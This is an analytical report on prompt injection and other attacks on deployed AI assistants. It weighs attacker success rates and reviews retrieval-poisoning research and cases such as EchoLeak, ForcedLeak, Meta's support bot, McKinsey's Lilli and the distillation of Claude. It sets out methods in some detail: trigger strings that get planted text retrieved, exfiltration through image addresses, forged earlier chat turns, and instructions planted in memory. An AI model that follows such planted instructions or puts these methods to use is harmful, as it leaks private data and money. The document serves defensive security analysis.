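The Mythos Preview figures come from *Section 8*, part of an online digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The digest also reports a test of browser agents in which attackers succeeded in one of 148 environments against Mythos Preview and in 80% of them against the earlier Opus 4.6. Digital Applied (2026) reports the coding figures.

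The Opus 5 results come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which adds that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. The headline goes further than the evidence, because zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and the result covers Anthropic's own browser software, not a claims assistant that a customer has built. Anthropic has since released newer models, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the company's September 2026 system card, reports that resistance to indirect injection improved again.

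Readers can misread such percentages if they overlook the number of tries. If tries are independent, a 2.0% success rate after 15 tries means about 0.13% per try, which gives an attacker a 13% chance of success after 100 tries. If the model instead failed 2% of the time on each try, that chance would be 87%.

### Why the formula overstates the attacker's chances

Real tries are not independent, and the published tests show several signs of this. CAISI tried each attack 25 times on five malicious tasks where its attacks had succeeded 57% of the time on average. The formula for independent tries predicts a success rate of almost exactly 100%, but the average rose only to 80%.

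An average hides the fact that the tasks differed in difficulty. Repeated tries help a great deal when an attack sometimes works, but not when it never does. Suppose, with invented figures, that attacks succeed on four tasks 95%, 90%, 70% and 30% of the time and never succeed on a fifth. The average is 57%. After 25 tries at each task, the first four will almost certainly have succeeded at least once and the fifth will still have failed, so the average rises to 80%.

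The Gray Swan contest shows the same effect on a larger scale. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success in about 80% of the scenarios, but participants succeeded in only 13, or 35%. The comparison is rough because some scenarios received more attempts than others, but the gap is large. Mythos Preview's rate of 4.8% after 100 tries is also below the prediction, which is 9.5% for a rate of 0.1% per try. However, the 0.1% is rounded, and a true rate of 0.05% would account for the difference.

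Lohn observed that tries can also fail together because they share a flaw. If the insurer's filter recognises a phrase in a text, sending that text 100 times is closer to one try than to 100. Varying the text, which is part of what a search program does, makes the tries less alike.

Learning has the opposite effect: an attacker who improves after each failure has a rising chance of success, so the formula underestimates how often later tries succeed. For example, the attacking model that beat Data Sentinel had almost no chance in its early attempts, but its late ones nearly always worked. In the Gray Swan contest, by contrast, the number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants as a group didn't become much more effective. Successes against a few models did rise suddenly when somebody discovered a template that worked widely.

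Outside a contest, the defender learns as well. Each attempt on the insurer's assistant leaves an email, a reply and perhaps a strange entry in the payment log. Suppose that after every failed attempt there is a probability d that the insurer notices and shuts the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

P = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If p is 2% and d is 5%, the attacker's chance of success never exceeds 29%, however many tries they make. Without the risk of discovery, it would be 87% after 100 tries and would keep rising.

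This changes which kind of tailoring is worth the effort. Searching on the live system uses up attempts that the insurer can see. Practising on a copy hides the failures from the insurer, although the supplier of the base model might see them. If practice raises the chance that a single email works from 2% to 40%, the thief's overall chance of success rises from 29% to 93%, with the insurer as watchful as before. An operator that judges an attack by its success rate over hundreds of visible attempts may therefore underestimate a rehearsed one, which could arrive as a single, ordinary-looking claim.

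## Getting the attack into the system

A rehearsed attack does nothing until the target's model reads it. An outsider can type it into a chat window, put it in something the system will read, or exploit an ordinary flaw in the programs around the model. The available routes depend on how the organisation has set up its system.

### The chat window

The insurer's assistant has no public chat window, but suppose the insurer adds one so customers can ask about their claims. An attacker needs to know very little to start, because every reply shows whether the last message worked. But the attacker can do only what the chat's access allows. If a chatbot only answers questions about opening hours, an attacker might get it to write something embarrassing, but not to pay a claim. If the chat's account can open only the logged-in customer's file, an attacker who takes control of the model still sees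 only their own claims.

Many office AI assistants accept questions only from employees. Balashov and colleagues simulated an attacker who could question such an assistant, and reconstructed a 500-word confidential report with 90% accuracy over 20 turns. But they assumed the attacker was an insider, or an outsider who had already tricked an employee into cooperating, which is a large part of an outsider's work.

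Attacks are much easier when a chatbot lets visitors forge earlier messages in the conversation. The chatbot needs those messages to make sense of the latest one, and some websites rely on the visitor's browser to send them all back each time. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), a study of chatbot plugins that website owners install from other companies, found eight plugins, used on 8,000 websites, that did this without checking whether the earlier messages were real. With seven of the eight, the visitor could also forge messages from the operator, which the model treated as additional system instructions. None of the eight showed the website's owner any sign of the attack.

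To use this flaw, an attacker has to know which plugin a site runs, and the page's code often reveals this. The attack fails if the server keeps its own copy of the conversation and ignores the browser's.

The rail operator Eurostar's chatbot had a similar mixture of weaknesses, which the security firm Pen Test Partners published in December 2025. They included prompt injection, a way past the guardrails, and chat identifiers that the system did not verify, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*.

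### Content that the system reads

An attacker who can't talk to the model can leave text where the system will find it. Email is the easiest route because anyone can write to a company. Shared documents, calendar invitations and web forms work the same way. The security firm Tenable found a less obvious route through server logs. An ordinary web request includes a short description of the visitor's browser, and an outsider can write anything in that description. The text may then end up in a log that Google's Gemini Cloud Assist later summarises for an administrator.

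An attacker using this route has to know which sources the system reads and what makes it read them. The attack fails if a spam filter blocks the email, if the assistant never opens the folder, or if nobody asks a question that makes the assistant retrieve the text.

The insurer's assistant reads every incoming email, so a thief who writes about their own claim can be fairly sure the model will see the text. Affecting somebody else's claim is harder. The thief's text would have to sit in the claim files until the assistant handled that claim, and the retrieval step would then have to pick it from thousands of documents.

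### The retrieval barrier

Many published tests skip the retrieval step, either by giving the model the malicious text directly or by having the user ask about the latest email when that email is the malicious one. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether systems would retrieve planted text in response to ordinary questions.

They studied systems that search with an embedding model, which turns the user's question *q* and each document *D* into lists of numbers representing their meaning. A document's score depends on how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

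sim(q, D) = E(q) · E(D) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(D)‖)

E(q) and E(D) are the two lists of numbers, and the highest possible score is 1. In these tests, the language model received the five highest-scoring documents, so planted text had to outscore the fifth-best genuine document.

An instruction to send files to a stranger has little in common with a question about travel expenses, so it scores low in a search for that question. Chang and colleagues used 11 standard collections, each containing between about 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, and planted one malicious text for each of 100 questions per collection. Without special preparation, none of the planted texts reached the top five results.

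They then divided the text into two parts. The *attack fragment* contains the instruction. The *trigger fragment* is a short string, by default ten tokens (words or parts of words), that serves only to make the whole text score well against an expected question. A program finds this string by trying thousands of random ones, keeping those that score best and making their tokens more likely in the next batch. The program only has to send text to the embedding model and get the numbers back, so it needs no access to the model's internals. The search cost as little as $0.21 per question.

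With a trigger of five to ten tokens, the planted text reached the top five almost every time on seven of the 11 collections. On two harder collections, it took about 15 tokens to get there more than 80% of the time. The attack was harder when the genuine documents scored higher, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. On one of the harder collections, the fifth-best genuine document scored 0.75 on average when the attack succeeded and as high as 0.82 when it failed. The insurer has thousands of windscreen claims that would compete with a planted text about windscreens, but perhaps only three claims about cars damaged by falling drones. The drone claims would be easier for a thief to hijack, though there would be few of them.

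The attacker has to predict roughly what someone will ask, but not the exact wording, since rephrasing the questions usually cut the retrieval rate by less than 10%. Guessing the embedding model matters more. Triggers built on a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model, while those built on OpenAI's averaged 74% across the models tested. Chang and colleagues suspect that a successful attacker needs to know the embedding model's design or guess it well. If the search finds a planted instruction only 10% of the time, and the instruction works 80% of the time once the model reads it, the attack succeeds 8% of the time overall.

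To test complete assistants, the researchers used the Enron emails. They chose an employee with a long enough email history, had a language model write ten questions the employee might ask, and planted one malicious email for each question. The assistants could search and send email, look up contacts and run code. The table shows how often each attack achieved its aim when it combined a trigger with the expected question.

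| Aim of the planted email | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Make the assistant give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Get it to send a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| Get it to send on a copy of the malicious instructions | 18% | 64% |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Run code that steals login keys (one agent) | 2% | 22% |
| Run code that steals login keys (several agents) | 80% | 36% |

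The search found the planted email at least 98% of the time in every row, so the low figures come from what the models did after reading it. GPT-4o almost never ran the malicious code when it worked alone, but a group of GPT-4o agents ran it 80% of the time. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code trusted it because the code came from another agent, and that it never saw the original email. An insurer that splits its assistant into separate agents for reading, planning and making payments might create the same problem.

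The study is good evidence that a search step does not keep malicious text out, but weaker evidence about how often today's assistants would obey it, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models resist injection much better. The researchers also tested only search by embedding. They acknowledge that either adding keyword search or using a further model to re-rank the results might reduce the attack's success.

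### EchoLeak, GeminiJack and ForcedLeak

Researchers have made real office products retrieve planted text, and have then extracted data from them. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot is the best documented of these attacks because one of its discoverers, Ravia (2025), described it in detail in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

The researchers sent an employee an email whose instructions seemed to be meant for the employee, so Microsoft's injection filter did not flag it. They also needed Copilot to retrieve the email. They considered spreading copies of the text across many meanings, but could not work out which copies to write because they did not know which embedding model Copilot used. Instead they sent one long email that covered many office topics, such as staff leave and onboarding, and repeated the instructions under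 each. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email when asked about various topics, but gives no success rate.

The instructions made Copilot take the most sensitive information in its context and add it to the web address of an image. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it failed to recognise one way of writing them. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee did not have to click anything. Copilot's page allowed images only from approved addresses, but one belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request. The service fetched the attacker's address, with the stolen information in it.

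Such an attack is called "zero-click", but the victim still had to use Copilot. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, assume that an employee asks Copilot about work at least occasionally, and the attacker has to wait for a suitable question.

EchoLeak could steal data through prompt injection without the victim clicking anything. The lack of a click was new, but data theft by prompt injection was not. The programmer Simon Willison described EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*). Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and neither company knew of any affected customers. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate the case when they describe EchoLeak as the first known time prompt injection was "weaponized" to steal data from a production system.

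Willison argues that such thefts need three things in one system: private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. Much of the ingenuity in EchoLeak went into finding a way to send data out. The insurer's assistant has one by design because it replies to whoever writes to it. A thief who got it to look up another customer's file could ask it to email back the contents, and only the output filter could stop it.

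GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, worked much like EchoLeak. The security firm Noma found it in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. The attacker put instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. According to SC Media, the attacker instructed Gemini to search for something such as emails from the sales department and add the results to an image address. The attack took effect only when an employee made a relevant search. Google has since fixed the flaw, which Noma called "an architectural weakness" (SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*).

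ForcedLeak, which Noma also discovered, used Web-to-Lead, a form that Salesforce customers can put on their websites for people such as conference attendees to leave their details for the sales team. The form's description field has plenty of room for instructions. It accepts about 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). Dataconomy (2025) reports that the researchers first asked Salesforce's Agentforce an off-topic question to see whether it would stray from its sales role, and it did.

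The retrieval barrier hardly mattered here because processing new enquiries is part of the sales team's job. When an employee asked Agentforce to deal with the attacker's enquiry, the agent also followed the hidden instructions and searched the customer database. The data could leave through a web address that Salesforce still trusted although its registration had expired. The Hacker News (2025) reports that anyone could buy the address for as little as $5. Noma told Salesforce about the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Information Security Buzz reports that the company had fixed it by 8 September. Salesforce tightened its rules on trusted addresses and regained control of the expired one.

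### What it would take to hit one customer

All three flaws were in the product, so an attacker could have used any of them against thousands of organisations. Targeting one organisation takes extra knowledge, some of which is easy to find.

| Attack | What an outsider can often find out | What the outsider has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Employees' names and email addresses | Who uses Copilot, and what they ask it |
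| GeminiJack | Employees' email addresses | Whether the firm uses Gemini Enterprise, and which searches its staff make |
| ForcedLeak | Whether the website has an enquiry form | Whether the form feeds Salesforce, and whether staff use Agentforce to process enquiries |

The last guess matters because ForcedLeak affected only Agentforce customers that had switched on Web-to-Lead (Paganini, 2025, *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*). But submitting a form takes almost no effort, so an attacker might skip the research and try the attack.

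The attacker also has to choose the right employee. Copilot could read only what the person using it could read, so an email to the receptionist would have exposed only files the receptionist could open. EchoLeak's instruction to take the most sensitive information available meant that the attacker didn't need to know what was there, but it left the model to choose what to take. An attacker who wants the draft of one contract has to email someone who can open it, then wait for that person to ask a question that leads the assistant to retrieve both the contract and the email.

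Attackers can rehearse more easily against a product than against a system a company has built for itself, because they can buy a subscription and practise against the real filters instead of a copy. But a supplier's fix, such as Microsoft's for EchoLeak, ends the campaign against every customer at once.

### Customer-service agents and ordinary software flaws

Tests by Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, are closer to the insurer's situation. Its researchers earned more than $50,000 in rewards in a few weekends by testing customer-service agents at various companies, according to *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026). Much of what they found has little to do with language models.

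Several agents could not tell who was writing to them. Some accepted forged sender addresses. In other cases, the mail system checked one address in a message, but the agent looked up the account belonging to another and sent the victim's data to the attacker. To use this flaw against the insurer, a thief would need a real policyholder's email address. The attack would fail if the assistant identified the customer by the address the mail system had checked and replied only to the address on file.

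Other flaws arose because companies often use their support address to register for other services, so password-reset codes arrive in the support inbox. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe sending an agent a harmless-looking instruction about the next message from one such service, then requesting a password reset from that service. The agent passed the code to the researchers, who could then log in as the company.

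The researchers also got a $4,200 refund approved with an email containing a fake earlier reply from the support team. The company's software displayed the fake reply as a real part of the conversation, and the agent treated it as permission. The website plugins had the same flaw, since they accepted a visitor's version of the chat. The insurer's payment software would block a refund that large, but a forged approval for 480 euros would be under its limit.

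A human reviewer may miss these attacks. An email can display one message and contain a different one in plain text, so the person approving the agent's work may see an ordinary request while the agent reads an instruction. The agent's sources can also mislead a reviewer. In one test, the researchers posted a forum comment about a discount code that did not exist. The company's software indexed the comment along with its official help pages, and the agent cited it to customers as a source. The comment needed no trigger fragment because it already resembled a question about discounts. It is therefore much easier for an attacker to get a false fact retrieved than an unrelated command.

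Ayoub and De Ceukelaire do not report how many agents they tested or how many resisted the attacks. Companies paid for the findings, which suggests that the flaws were real, but the rewards do not show how common they are.

In the AI deployments that the security firm SRLabs has tested, the easiest way in was an ordinary security flaw, such as a debugging page left switched on, an account with too many permissions, or a login token that the assistant should not have had (SRLabs' *AI Security*). SRLabs sells such tests and gives no figures, but its findings are consistent with Microsoft's Azure exercise, which began with a valid login. An attacker who takes this route needs to know which software the organisation runs and where, but may not need a prompt injection. The route fails if the organisation has fixed the flaw or if the flawed program isn't connected to anything worth reaching.

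### Attacks that persist and spread

An attacker may need access that lasts beyond the first entry. For example, a thief who needs 75 payouts would prefer not to inject the assistant 75 times. Brodt and colleagues call this persistence and make it the fourth of seven stages in their model of "promptware", or malware-like prompts. It follows entry, jailbreaking and reconnaissance, and precedes remote control, spread and the attacker's final action. Attackers can skip or combine stages.

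Persistence means that the malicious instructions outlast a single exchange. In the weaker form, they sit in an email or document and take effect only when the system retrieves them. In the stronger form, the attacker gets them into the assistant's long-term memory, which the software includes in the model's input every time. If the insurer's assistant had such a memory, a planted sentence saying that a certain garage needs no photographs would affect every claim, whereas the same sentence in a claim note would matter only when a search found it. Of the 36 incidents and demonstrations that Brodt and colleagues reviewed, 17 had some form of persistence. Nine of those relied on retrieval, and six did not.

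Remote control lets an attacker change the instructions after the attack has begun. It requires persistence and a system that fetches outside text. Brodt and colleagues found only two cases that achieved remote control through prompts alone. In one, from October 2024, researchers stored an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep checking a public page for new commands.

In eleven of the 36 cases, the attack spread from one agent, program or user to another. The Morris II worm, a research demonstration from March 2024, used instructions in an email to make an AI assistant copy those instructions into the messages it sent, where other assistants could pick them up.

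Such a worm has to pass the retrieval barrier again at every new mailbox. Chang and colleagues tested a retrieval method that very probably comes from the same worm. It added general company information to the email, and it almost never worked in their setting. Their own trigger got the email retrieved every time, though the assistant did not always copy the instructions onward. Every extra mailbox also adds someone who might report the attack, so a thief interested in one insurer has little reason to release a worm. Spreading instructions inside the company could be more useful to the thief. If the claims assistant writes summaries that an accounting assistant later reads, an instruction in a summary might reach a system that no outsider can email.

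Brodt and colleagues argue that attacks are passing through more of these stages, but their paper gives inconsistent totals for cases with four or more. The total is at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction, though the lower figure covers only 2025 and January 2026. Their table lists 22 such cases, 13 with four stages and nine with five.

| Period | Cases reviewed | Four or more stages |
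|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 22 |

No case had more than five stages. The rise over time depends partly on how Brodt and colleagues define a stage. They count four stages in EchoLeak, and one of these is persistence because the email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot found it. By that standard, almost any attack on an assistant that searches old messages counts as persistent, however little effort the attacker put into it. Some of the increase therefore reflects what companies have connected to their models since 2023, rather than more elaborate work by attackers.

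## Documented campaigns against named systems

In the spring of 2026, thieves took over Instagram accounts by writing to an AI assistant that Meta had built to help locked-out users. The attack is unusually well documented publicly because US states require companies to report certain breaches and some states publish the reports.

### Meta's support assistant

In March 2026, Meta announced that every Facebook and Instagram account would get an AI support assistant able to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Attackers needed little more than a victim's username and an email address they controlled. 404 Media describes a video, shared in Telegram groups, in which an attacker asks the assistant to link a new address to the target's account and promises to send back the code. Such videos circulated while attackers were taking over prominent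 accounts, including those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Hackers also offered stolen account names for sale, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

Meta explained the incident in a 5 June letter to Nebraska's attorney general, *Incident Notification* (2026). The assistant could email a password-reset link to a user who asked for one. The software should have checked that the address given matched the one on the account, and refused if it did not. Because of a bug in what Meta calls "a separate code path", it sent the link to any address an attacker supplied.

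The thief lied to the assistant by claiming somebody else's account. But a language model cannot tell from a chat who is typing, and the request contained nothing posing as an instruction from Meta. Willison (2026), in *1st June 2026*, wrote that the case hardly counts as prompt injection, and blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that could hand over an account in one go. The evidence supports him, since an identity check failed and a model that resisted every injection would have sent the same links.

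Meta also maintains that the tool itself "worked properly". That is harder to accept, because Meta let the assistant start a password reset for anyone who asked. The assistant could also reach the faulty code, and Meta took that code out of service by switching the assistant off.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives the best figure for the scale, listing 20,225 people affected. It dates the breach to 17 April, 44 days before Meta discovered it on 31 May. Meta describes its Nebraska count of 37 people as an upper bound because the real owners may have requested some of the resets, and the national total is probably an upper bound too. Both figures are for likely break-ins, not attempts. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that thieves could request resets for accounts with two-factor authentication but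 could not get into them.

The dates are less certain. Engadget, citing 404 Media, reports that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March, weeks before the starting date Meta gives. The Next Web reports that takeovers continued after Meta announced a fix. Meta does not explain in its letter how it found out, but 31 May fell on the weekend when the takeovers became news, so publicity may have alerted Meta before its own monitoring did.

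The attack was targeted because it worked only against Meta's system and depended on knowing what that system would do. But once the method was on Telegram, attacking each further account took only a short chat. In Herley's terms, studying the organisation was a fixed cost, and after somebody had done it, everyone else could attack its users with little effort.

The insurer could make the same mistake with bank details. If its assistant can change the account that receives a payout, a thief can steal the money just by sending an email in a policyholder's name. The payment software should send money only to an account that the insurer has already verified, whatever the assistant requests.

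### The face-recognition fraud in Shanghai

Starting in 2018, two people got past the face recognition check that Shanghai's tax authority used to confirm the identity of people who registered with it by phone. MITRE's ATLAS entry describes the fraud and classes it as an incident rather than an exercise.

Two people bought identity details and high-resolution photographs of real people on the black market. They used software to turn each photograph into a short video of the face moving and blinking, and modified phones to feed the video to the tax system in place of the camera's picture. The system accepted the videos, and the pair used a shell company to issue false tax invoices.

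The attack did not use adversarial examples. The face recogniser identified the face correctly but treated a recording as a live person, because the surrounding software accepted whatever the phone presented as camera footage.

ATLAS puts the proceeds at over $77 million. That is probably too high, because Chinese news reports of the prosecution gave a similar sum, about 500 million yuan, as the face value of the false invoices. Chinese businesses use such invoices to reduce their tax, and a forger sells each one for only a fraction of its face value.

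### McKinsey's Lilli

In February 2026 the security firm CodeWall attacked Lilli, an internal McKinsey platform that lets more than 43,000 employees chat with AI models and search company documents. Lilli was a real McKinsey system, whereas Zenity's researchers had attacked a replica of a McKinsey agent.

CodeWall used its own AI agent, which started with a domain name and no password. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent suggested the target, citing McKinsey's published policy on reporting flaws and recent updates to Lilli. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints (addresses where other programs can send requests to the platform), 22 of which required no login.

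One of these open endpoints saved users' searches in a database and had an SQL injection flaw. Developers normally prevent such flaws by passing a user's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never runs the text. Lilli's developers had done this for the values in each request but not for the field names. If a request contained a field called "search" with the value "car prices", the software handled "car prices" safely but copied "search" straight into the command, so anyone could change the command by changing the field name. The agent spotted the flaw because the database's error messages repeated the field names, and it needed fifteen more attempts to work out how the command was built.

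CodeWall reports that within two hours the agent could read and alter the whole production database. It says this access exposed 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. The agent also found 95 configurations for 12 types of model, including the system prompts.

Lilli's prompts were in the same database, so an intruder could have rewritten them with one command. CodeWall did not do this, but it would be worse than an ordinary prompt injection. A sentence hidden in an invoice works only if the insurer's model follows it instead of the system prompt. If an intruder edited the system prompt itself, the model would apply the new instructions to every claim up to the payment ceiling.

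CodeWall notified McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day. CodeWall published its account on 9 March. Two days later, McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said the firm had fixed it within hours. McKinsey added that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics company, found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data or confidential client information.

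The two accounts can both be true. CodeWall counted what its agent could have read, while McKinsey denied only that somebody had read client information. CodeWall says it saw live data and an employee's identifier, which McKinsey could acknowledge without contradicting itself. The accounts would conflict if CodeWall had read many of the chats, because consultants used them to discuss client work, but CodeWall says it looked only at what it needed to confirm the flaws.

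BeyondMachines' *Autonomous Agent Exploits SQL Injection in McKinsey AI Platform Lilli* reports doubts from independent analysts, who note that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof. They suggest that its figures may count database rows rather than records it retrieved, which would explain how CodeWall could give a total for messages it had mostly not opened. The total is also rather high. CodeWall says Lilli receives over 500,000 prompts a month. Even at that rate since January 2023, with one reply to each prompt, there would be only 38 million messages. Heavier use or automated messages could account for the rest.

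McKinsey's finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as the logs its investigators had. Operators can set a database to record every change, so CodeWall's argument that a changed prompt leaves no trace in the logs is too sweeping. Neither company has published what Lilli recorded.

### OpenAI employees' accounts

In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. They had spent months studying AI companies. They began at OpenAI's public help forum, which they suspected could be a way into other OpenAI services because visitors signed in to it with their OpenAI accounts (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026, *Hacking OpenAI*).

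The forum runs on Discourse, a widely used program that the researchers had examined before and found difficult to attack, so they looked at the components it depends on. On 23 July they noticed that Discourse passed one type of image file to a conversion program that relied on an image library called libheif. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect the installed copy of the library. The model found that the copy lacked some security fixes, although the library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before.

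Early on 25 July the researchers used the flaw to take control of the forum. A second flaw, in OpenAI's sign-in system, let them move from the forum into the accounts of employees who had logged in there. Some employees had connected their accounts to other services, including OpenAI's internal code on GitHub. To prove their access without reading anything secret, the researchers used one employee's Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to propose a harmless change to the company's main code repository. The operation took less than 72 hours.

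The intruder was logged in as an employee, and Codex followed their instructions, so the attack did not need prompt injection. If an assistant is connected to code, email and chat, one stolen login gives access to all of them. CBS News' headline *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) is accurate if "ChatGPT" means the accounts. The article also presents the case as a sign of how vulnerable large language models are, but the researchers never attacked OpenAI's model.

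OpenAI learned of the attack from the researchers who carried it out. After taking over the forum, they sent a report through the company's bug bounty programme on the morning of 25 July. They entered the employees' accounts that afternoon. OpenAI confirmed a fix the same evening and later paid them $6,500.

OpenAI disputes that rootxharsh and colleagues had permission to test the forum. In its comment on the payment, which they include in their timeline, OpenAI points out that the bounty programme explicitly excluded such testing. It paid for the flaw in its own sign-in system. The payment and the fix are good evidence that this flaw was real, but Hacktron is the only source for how far an intruder could have gone through the connected accounts.

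### The large-scale copying of Claude

Other attackers try to copy the model's abilities. In distillation, developers train one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing it to Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

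The companies' main preparation was getting access to Claude, because Anthropic does not sell it in China. They used resellers that run large networks of fake accounts and replace each account that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed prompts meant to copy Claude with other customers' requests. The companies then sent many similar prompts about the skills they wanted, mainly programming, reasoning and tool use. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, which is valuable training material. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

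Anthropic found the campaigns in its own traffic. It linked them to the companies through IP addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their platforms.

The reported numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July alone, and more than 23 million to Moonshot (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a rate that would have matched February's total for all three companies in less than a week. Anthropic now counted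 seven Chinese laboratories that had tried to copy Claude since February.

One of these laboratories tailored its attack to Claude, whose developers hide most of its reasoning from users. The laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the hidden reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the laboratory built a larger campaign on the few techniques that worked. Researchers tailor attacks in a similar way in tests, and Nasr and colleagues automated this kind of search.

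The totals include some prompts that were not written for copying. Anthropic says that Moonshot also passed its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its model, Kimi. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers' messages sometimes contained passwords and company code, and the customers had no reason to think they were being sent to an American firm.

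None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries. CSET has published a translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*.

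In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory on distillation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Citizen Digital's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'* reports that a Chinese ministry called the accusations "groundless" and a pretext for an industrial monopoly. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that the reply did not address the allegations against individual companies.

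Fortune (2026) raises the question of where illicit copying ends and ordinary industry practice begins. Anthropic's case is strongest on the false identities and stolen payment cards, which are fraud whatever one thinks of distillation. Its objection to using Claude's answers to train a competitor is more contestable.

Anthropic can reliably count requests to its own service, but outsiders cannot check how it decided who sent them or why. It also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with the companies it accuses and used the February announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The US advisory supports the accusations, though it comes from a government in the same dispute with China.

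The campaigns were sustained and adapted to Claude's defences. The advisory alleges similar copying from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

### Injections found in bulk

Google and several security companies have reported finding large numbers of prompt injections on public websites or in email. Most such injections are generic by design, because whoever puts them on a public page cannot know which assistant will read them. In 2025, for example, some academics hid instructions in their papers telling any AI reviewer to praise the work, regardless of which journal or model received it.

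Criminals use generic injections too. Anthropic lists prompt injection of LiteLLM and OpenClaw deployments among the methods of opportunistic hackers, alongside mass scanning for known flaws and searching public code for passwords. These attackers look for any system they can get into and decide afterwards what it is worth. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside.

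It is difficult to count the injections aimed at one organisation because their wording often doesn't reveal the target. An instruction that mentions a firm's internal tool is clearly tailored, but a thief who emails an insurer's AI assistant has no need to name the insurer, so the instruction would look generic in a researcher's collection. Some collection methods also miss targeted injections. A search of public web pages cannot find an injection in an invoice that a garage sent only to the insurer. An email-security vendor might see it, but only if the insurer is a customer and the vendor's software recognises the text as an attack, and a careful attacker would have tested the text beforehand to avoid detection.

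A large number of injections on the web is good evidence that generic attacks are common, but it provides almost no information about targeted ones. The known crimes don't provide it either, because neither the Instagram thieves nor the Shanghai fraudsters used hidden instructions.

### Crime and research

| Target | Attacker | Main weakness | What the target has confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's support assistant | Criminals | No check on the email address | The flaw and the takeovers |
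| Shanghai's tax system | Criminals | Trust in the phone's camera feed | The authorities prosecuted |
| McKinsey's Lilli | A security firm | An SQL injection flaw | The flaw, but no access to client data |
| OpenAI employees' accounts | A security firm | Flaws in the forum and the sign-in system | The sign-in flaw |
| Claude | Rival AI companies, according to Anthropic | Access through false accounts | Anthropic is the accuser |

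Researchers stop once they have shown that an attack works, so their cases are better evidence of how far an attacker could get than of how much harm attackers do. Hacktron, for example, did not need to stay undetected for a month, as a criminal might.

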